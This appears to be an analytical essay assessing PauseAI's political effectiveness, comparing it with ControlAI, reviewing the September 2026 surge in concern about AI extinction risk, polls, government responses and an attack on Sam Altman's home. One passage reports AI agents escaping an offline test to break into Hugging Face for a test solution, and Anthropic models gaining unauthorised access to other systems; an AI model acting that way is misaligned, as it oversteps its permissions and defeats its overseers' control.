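Little is public about the results of PauseAI US. Alvaro Cuba, its development director, wrote in a comment under da Rui and Fournes's post that the group had three employees and that its top priority was getting volunteers across the country to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. He did not say how many meetings they had held or name any bill they had influenced.

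Another commenter said his main reason for not donating to PauseAI Global was that it had no presence in the United States or China. He guessed that lobbying in Washington was about three times as likely to produce a treaty as lobbying in Canberra, but admitted he had no evidence for the number. An Australian volunteer replied that countries outside the race could propose terms that neither superpower would see as surrender. That is a reasonable argument for working in middle powers, but their governments would have to want a treaty first, and PauseAI's lobbying has not yet led any of them to propose one.

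### What protesters add to professional lobbying

PauseAI regards lobbying politicians as a sideline, but ControlAI, a professional advocacy group that campaigns against superintelligence, does it full-time. Its staff meet politicians one at a time, explain the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a statement. An assessment by lgonza and other members of Torchbearer Community reports that 125 British parliamentarians signed in the sixteen months to May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, with about three staff doing the work. Torchbearer Community collaborates with ControlAI, and some ControlAI staff founded it. ControlAI also commented on a draft of the assessment, and lgonza and the co-authors chose which past campaigns to compare with ControlAI's. The signature count is therefore easier to trust than the conclusion that this was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns in recent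 British politics.

ControlAI has clearly done better than PauseAI UK at Westminster. About 46 MPs have signed its statement, compared with 14 for PauseAI UK's DeepMind letter, and the statement is more demanding. It says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Like the letter, it does not ask for a pause.

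ControlAI also had a clearer influence on the cyber security bill. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group's work with Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, on a proposal to let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by September peers were calling for the same kind of emergency powers. PauseAI UK had raised the problem of safe shutdown two months before Sobel's amendment, but his proposal is better known.

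The assessment also estimates how well emails from the public work, which is rarely measured. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which won an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Face-to-face briefings won over nearly half of the politicians who had not already supported the cause. If PauseAI's New Delhi emails worked as well as ControlAI's, they gained a few supporters across all the countries involved.

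The strongest evidence for a mass movement in the same comparison is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs from 2005. It was less efficient than ControlAI at collecting signatures, but Parliament passed the law it wanted, the Climate Change Act, in 2008. The Big Ask had well over 100 staff, a coalition of more than 100 charities, and a public that already accepted the problem. PauseAI has none of these, so the Big Ask shows what a movement far larger than PauseAI can do.

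A few volunteers may still be useful where politicians hear from nobody else about AI. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalled that at his first meeting, a politician's staff told him no constituent had ever raised AI with them. He also described a Tasmanian volunteer whose single letter to an MP led to the offer of a meeting. Ten letters might get such a politician interested, but they would not protect a politician who then took on the AI industry.

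Politicians can also act without any such pressure. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, cited the US government's 2026 ban on Anthropic's Fable model, which no visible movement had demanded. Fournes conceded that it was too strong to say policymakers never act without a constituency. He answered that another executive could undo such a decision overnight, and that a lasting international pause would need voters behind it. This argument for a movement is better than the original because it explains what voters would add even when a government is already willing to act.

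In practice the two kinds of work overlap. ControlAI has a large mailing list and has started local groups, while PauseAI Germany has its own lobbyist and works closely with ControlAI. Most of PauseAI's best political results, including the Westminster Hall debate and the Bundestag briefings, came from a few capable people dealing directly with politicians, so they provide little evidence for or against the theory that a mass of voters will change what politicians dare to do.

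### Do amateurs do harm?

Some people involved in AI policy think that PauseAI's volunteers make their work harder. In an online argument about the group, one critic compared the volunteers to a beginner from a casual league who tries to join a professional football match. The beginner makes the team look bad, and the other players waste energy guarding against his mistakes. A defender of PauseAI replied that none of the professionals were trying to score, since they were not asking for a halt. Someone called this completely false but could not say more. The critic's objection is therefore hard to assess, because if the professionals' best work is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether protesters are damaging it.

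Da Rui and Fournes reply that critics misunderstand the purpose of constituents' letters, which is to show that voters care, while expert briefers make the argument. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In their view, even a clumsy letter counts because its writer took the time to find the right politician and think about what to say. They add that the volunteers who meet politicians in person are typically experienced.

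The reply that effort proves commitment is convincing for letters that people write themselves. It is less convincing for messages sent with PauseAI's Activoice tool, which finds the politician and drafts the text, because the tool increases the number of messages by removing most of the effort. Some of the volunteers who attend meetings have also been inexperienced. The Australian co-founder spent about six hours on his first email and called his performance at the meeting that followed "woeful". His chapter now shares sample emails and offers newcomers an experienced companion, which deals with much of the problem.

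A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post, davekasten, had a different complaint, about how Holly Elmore, the leader of PauseAI US, attacks people in AI safety on social media. He said she had attacked him and staff at ARI, an organisation that lobbies Congress, and that this made it hard for others to work with PauseAI US. Cuba defended her for confronting people who join AI companies and telling them it is wrong. Training volunteers would not settle this dispute, which is about how a professional leader treats possible allies. Another commenter thought any damage would spread to PauseAI Global because of the shared name, even if the two organisations say they are separate.

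Neither side has identified a politician who turned away from AI safety because of a bad letter, or one who changed position because of a large number of letters. In 2026, PauseAI was setting up a database to log its contacts with politicians and their responses. If chapters fill it in honestly, it could show how often letters lead to meetings and how often meetings lead to votes.

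## Public support for an international halt and PauseAI's part in it

PauseAI had been warning for three years that AI could kill everyone before the idea became major news in about a week in September 2026. Tens of thousands of people signed up to its British campaign. PauseAI did little to cause this. AI agents had been breaking into computer systems all summer, and researchers who build AI then announced that they feared for human survival. PauseAI mostly gave newly worried people something to join, and other groups were competing to recruit them.

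### The surge of September 2026

In July, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the technology company Hugging Face and stole data over several days. Tuquero (2026) explains in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that OpenAI had been testing the agents with no internet access and weaker safeguards against hacking than usual. The agents got online and attacked Hugging Face because they had concluded it would have the solution to their test. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that around 700 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations' systems.

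On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him the same night. Hubinger put the risk that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent "within the next decade", and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. News reports soon combined the two warnings. Foot, for instance, wrote of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade, using Hubinger's number with Coxon's much earlier date.

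More warnings followed within days. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for an October protest, lists several with their dates.

| September 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3rd | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8th | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger gives his estimate of more than 10 per cent |
| 10th | Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, writes that AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down" |
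| 12th | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower improvement of AI models |
| 14th | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warns that humans could lose control of the future to AI |
| 15th | PauseAI UK protests outside Downing Street, and a senior minister responds to the insiders' warnings |

Foot, who spoke to Miller at the Downing Street protest, dates it to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction': AI Protesters Take Scientists' Warning to Downing Street* (2026) dates it to the following day. That Tuesday, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told the Trades Union Congress in Brighton that Britain should "heed the warnings" of those at the forefront of developing AI. She promised to work with other countries and mentioned guardrails but not a pause (*First Secretary of State Louise Haigh's speech to the Trade Union Congress*, Haigh,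 2026). She attributed the warnings to developers, and on either date the protest came too late to have had much effect on her speech.

### Insiders or campaigners?

Miller gave Coxon most of the credit. He told Foot that PauseAI had grown fairly steadily for three years, and then "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

Other insiders had said much the same before, with far less effect. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. PauseAI was campaigning during all three episodes, so its work cannot easily explain why only the last one spread. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was anger about data centres. Americans turned against them in February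 and March 2026, so Coxon had an audience that already distrusted the industry. He also suggests an "availability cascade", a term used by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a process in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and which can begin almost by accident. Lichtenberg does not mention PauseAI in his explanation, which is about the United States and may fit Britain less well.

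Coxon did not refer his readers to PauseAI either. Fortune (2026) pointed out that he appealed mainly to other researchers at AI companies.

The case for PauseAI is that it was ready for a shock like Coxon's resignation. Da Rui and Fournes had been preparing for one, and PauseAI volunteers were at the gates of Downing Street about a week after his post. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that one of them, Laiba Rehman, had put her university studies on hold to work on AI safety and helped organise an emergency protest after he quit.

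The surge they expected came, but their claim that only an existing movement could use it looks weaker. Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit founded by experienced organisers with established partners, launched in August 2026 and by 20 October was holding rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. Without PauseAI, somebody else would probably have recruited many of the same people, though perhaps more slowly in Britain and for a vaguer demand. PauseAI UK could learn more about its influence by asking new supporters when they first heard of a pause, and from whom.

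### Who asked for a halt first?

PauseAI adopted its demand from earlier calls for a pause. The Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for one in March 2023. A week later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an indefinite, worldwide pause in a *TIME* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023). PauseAI took up this stronger version two months later.

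In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone and that governments must stop it by treaty. PauseAI relies on their institute for treaty texts, so the institute seems to have influenced PauseAI more than the reverse. The next month the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe. Its signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The proposed ban is narrower than PauseAI's pause, because it would let companies keep training more powerful systems short of superintelligence.

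Legislators had also begun to act before Coxon resigned. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules, and an instruction to seek international agreements. These proposals are close to PauseAI's programme. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. No public evidence shows that PauseAI US contributed to the proposal.

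Alex Sobel announced in a July article for PoliticsHome that he would table a bill to prohibit superintelligence in Britain and pursue a global ban. He had already worked with ControlAI on the data-centre shutdown amendment, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans. ControlAI is therefore more likely than PauseAI to have influenced Sobel's bill.

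PauseAI claims to have been first with one idea. Its invitation to the February march said that Demis Hassabis had expressed support for a "pause in principle", meaning one that every other developer joined under independent monitoring, "just two years after" PauseAI first called for it. This shows only that PauseAI called for a pause before Hassabis expressed support for one. The 2023 letter had already proposed the general idea to every major laboratory, including Hassabis's.

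Other protest groups have called for their own versions of a halt. Stop AI, formed in Oakland in 2024, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Irreplaceable's demand in October was "Freeze AI Now", which it modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign that filled Central Park in 1982. The group lists 18 partners for the walkout, including the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is on the list. PauseAI therefore does not appear to have formally taken part in the autumn's largest American action by number of cities, though some members of the two groups may have walked out anyway.

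Some of the crowds were small. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen people at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs about water and data centres.

### What the polls measure

Pollsters have asked about different things, and only one of the questions below comes close to PauseAI's demand. ControlAI ran a British poll with YouGov in autumn 2023. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) includes a Quinnipiac result. The most recent figure comes from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026).

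| Date | Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | ControlAI and YouGov, Britain | A global ban on AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News and YouGov, US | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac, US | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
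| October 2026 | AP-NORC, US | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

The questions and countries differ between rows, so the table isn't evidence of a rising trend. Being concerned about a threat is also a weaker position than thinking it likely. The change in American opinion on data centres is better documented. Lichtenberg reports that it went from an even three-way split to majority opposition early in 2026, though many opponents were worried about electricity bills.

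The 2023 poll suggests that many people supported a ban before they had heard of PauseAI, rather than being persuaded by it. PauseAI was about five months old at the time. ControlAI campaigns for such a ban and may have chosen wording that encouraged support, but even after a generous allowance for this, a lot of people still supported it.

The AP-NORC figure of 64 per cent also doesn't measure support for a treaty, because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want tougher testing, protection for jobs, or fewer data centres nearby, and still object to an international agency inspecting American computers. A more useful poll would ask whether people would support a binding treaty after describing its drawbacks and the need to trust China. Miller expects the drawbacks to seem small. He told Foot that a pause is easier to ask for than action on climate change, since nobody has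 to stop using energy and companies only have to refrain from building the next generation of AI. People could keep their current chatbots, which 85 per cent of chatbot users in the Yahoo poll found at least somewhat helpful.

Few people who agree have joined protests. Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), a German report on why so few people worried about AI protest, covers a PauseAI rally in Berlin that September, one of the first of its kind in Germany. It profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. About a decade earlier, he had thought that superintelligence was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, others would take care of it.

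Schmidt's old reasons probably still keep many people from protesting. The events of 2026 made the first two harder to believe but may have strengthened the third, since worried voters could now see senators, chief executives and a deputy prime minister discussing the problem. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that about 90 people came to the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November to ask Germany to start negotiations on an international agreement.

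### What governments agreed to

The British government's tone changed unevenly over the autumn. On 1 October the AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). By 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was telling MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*.

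Burnham wants countries to agree on four guardrails, covering human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse, and plans to seek a compact on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI and will chair it. None of these measures would stop a company from training a more powerful model. He spoke nine days after PauseAI's march to Downing Street, but Self's report points to other reasons. AISI had written to him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A recent cyberattack on the welfare department appeared to involve AI tools. He had also just talked to Amodei and Hassabis.

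A treaty that halted frontier AI would need the United States and China, and their talks produced less than the headlines suggested. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for dealing with incidents, Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Donald Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military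 SI* that no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

The two governments did not announce a pause, a limit on training or a system of inspection. No published account appears to link either meeting to public campaigning. Burnham's first guardrail is nearly the same as China's phrase, and a government can endorse human control without giving up any system it hopes to build.

### Is the alarm manufactured?

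Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, raise their valuations and attract rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Others accuse the protesters of exaggerating it. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative American blog, mocked a small march outside OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026.

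Coxon answered the first charge by telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and so gained nothing from a higher valuation. Miller said he could understand why people suspected a marketing stunt and wished the danger were a hoax. *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* (Fersen, 2026) argues that German critics confuse a warning with an advertisement. People who want to ban superintelligence are not selling it, although companies do use it as a sales pitch, as when Mark Zuckerberg promised everybody a personal superintelligence.

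These replies address the insiders' motives well, but not whether the insiders are right. Giving up equity is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but Axios, which took the warnings seriously, still called them "impossible to validate or appraise". The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence that something is wrong, because outsiders investigated it, but it falls far short of establishing a risk of extinction. The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that the warnings are true, because a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one.

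### Could someone else take over the movement?

A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post passed on a worry from a private group chat that PauseAI's organisers are building political will but aren't especially skilled politicians, so more skilled ones will take control of it. As a precedent, the commenter cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator meant to protect the public from the railroads, which the railroads arguably came to use against their competitors. In the AI version, the leading companies would win seats on the body that decides which research is allowed, obtain an exemption for their own "safety" work, and continue the dangerous research while everyone else has to stop.

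One of the post's authors agreed that this was a real danger and proposed to guard against it by making the demand so precise that nobody could dilute it unnoticed, and by training members to expect such tricks. According to a director of PauseAI Australia, when a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague with experience in climate campaigning warned within minutes that companies could exploit them, as they had with greenwashing. This is encouraging, but resisting an industry's lobbyists during treaty negotiations is much harder than spotting a bad idea in a friendly meeting.

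Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, disagrees that the public is a "wild and crazy god" that campaigners would be rash to wake. She thinks too little regulation would be vastly worse than too much, and that badly designed rules would often slow AI by accident, which she would accept. Her argument answers the fear of clumsy rules better than it answers the group chat's scenario, in which the rules slow everyone except the companies closest to superintelligence. PauseAI has particular reason to take that scenario seriously, because the agency it wants would decide who may build such systems.

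The more immediate risk is that PauseAI drifts towards general hostility to AI. The Australian director who guessed that about half of recruits care more about other harms said his chapter's volunteers keep to extinction when they talk to politicians and journalists. When someone raises data centres, he said, they stick to the facts and steer the conversation back. Another commenter said this was quite different from what they had seen of PauseAI in Britain, where the group had marched with Pull the Plug. If Lichtenberg is right that anger about data centres gave Coxon his audience, PauseAI will find it hard to grow quickly without recruiting people whose main grievance is something other than extinction risk.

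### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco, and security staff put out the fire. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, April 2026).

The suspect had belonged to PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat service. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all violence, and said he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said he had no role in the group, that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence, and that one had been "ambiguous". The Decoder (2026) reported that in early December he had written on the server that it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, and PauseAI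 removed him from the server after the attack. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Stop AI also condemned the attack and said that, as far as it knew, nobody ever associated with the group was involved.

Anyone could join the server, and nothing in these reports suggests that PauseAI encouraged or knew of a plan. A narrower concern is that a movement telling people they may all soon die will attract some who are desperate. The volunteer moderator's warning in December shows that someone was watching the server, but such a warning is a limited safeguard.

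### A shared name

The coverage also showed how little outsiders distinguish between the two PauseAI organisations. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), a report on the groups facing questions after the attack, included a photograph of Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, although the statement about the Discord server came from PauseAI Global.

Davekasten, who had complained about Elmore's attacks on people in AI safety, argued that donors could not judge PauseAI Global without knowing how closely the two groups had originally been linked. He would not give to Global while it kept the name and left out that history. A member of PauseAI's staff promised a fuller account. Another commenter read Elmore's posts after seeing the complaint and found much to like in them, so her style may win some supporters and lose others. The quarrel seems confined so far to people who already follow AI safety closely,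 but they include many of the donors PauseAI Global was asking to keep it going.
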